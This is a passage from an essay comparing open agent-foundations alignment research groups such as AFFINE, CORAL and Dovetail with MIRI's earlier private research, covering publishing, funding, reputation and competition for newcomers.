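Researchers who now work in the open disagree about whether aiming for presentable work helps research. Altair thinks it is mostly an error that the community around LessWrong publishes so little in academic venues, and is open to the idea that aiming for papers would produce more results. Halfway through their seminar, AFFINE's organizers called everyone together and told them to stop trying so hard to produce something presentable, because it was keeping them from the real problem. Their reasoning resembles MIRI's old argument that an audience distracts researchers,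 although the seminar kept nothing secret.

AFFINE may be right about the first month, but over several years, researchers who produce nothing that strangers can read will get criticism only from friends. The organizers seem aware of this, since their plans for the next seminar include working out how to meet academics. Kosoy and CHAI had less need of such a plan because universities supplied supervisors, students and referees from outside MIRI's circle, which publishing on a forum does not do by itself.

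### Money, people and reputation

The open groups were much smaller than MIRI.

| Group | People | Money |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI in 2020 | About 20 research staff early in the year | Slightly above $7.4 million |
| CORAL in one year | Two researchers | About $400,000 |
| Dovetail's first fellowship | Altair and four fellows, who set their own hours | $60,000 grant |
| AFFINE's 2026 seminar | 30 participants, plus mentors and staff | $179,520 budget |

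MIRI spent about 18 times as much in 2020 as CORAL did in the year compared, and much of that went to private research with no public results. CORAL published far more papers per dollar, but the two groups had different aims, and a group working on a harder problem can reasonably publish less.

The people differ too, since Demski and Kosoy had spent years developing their ideas with MIRI's support before they had to find most of their money elsewhere. Readers who gave to Demski knew him from *Embedded Agency* and other work he did at MIRI. An unknown mathematician who posted the same research plan in 2024 might have attracted neither coauthors nor donors, so some of the apparent benefit of openness may come from the reputation Demski earned at MIRI.

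The open groups now face more competition for talented newcomers. In 2018 only a handful of teams worked on technical alignment, but in 2026 a newcomer can choose among many projects that experiment on existing AI models. Altair noted that such a project can often produce a paper within three months, about the time his fellows needed just to get started. AFFINE's organizers complained that status and funding steer newcomers toward problems with quick, visible results. Openness might therefore have attracted more people to agent foundations in 2018 than it can now.

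Demski comes closest to a controlled comparison, because he worked on tiling both at MIRI and after leaving. He drafted *Understanding Trust* in 2024, the year he left, and by the end of 2025 he had published it with two new coauthors and finished the sequel. But he also lost daily contact with his old colleagues, spent months looking for money, and gained much better tools. By mid-2026 he was reporting that a new Claude model, which he would also have had at MIRI, had passed a "tipping point" that let him keep making progress.
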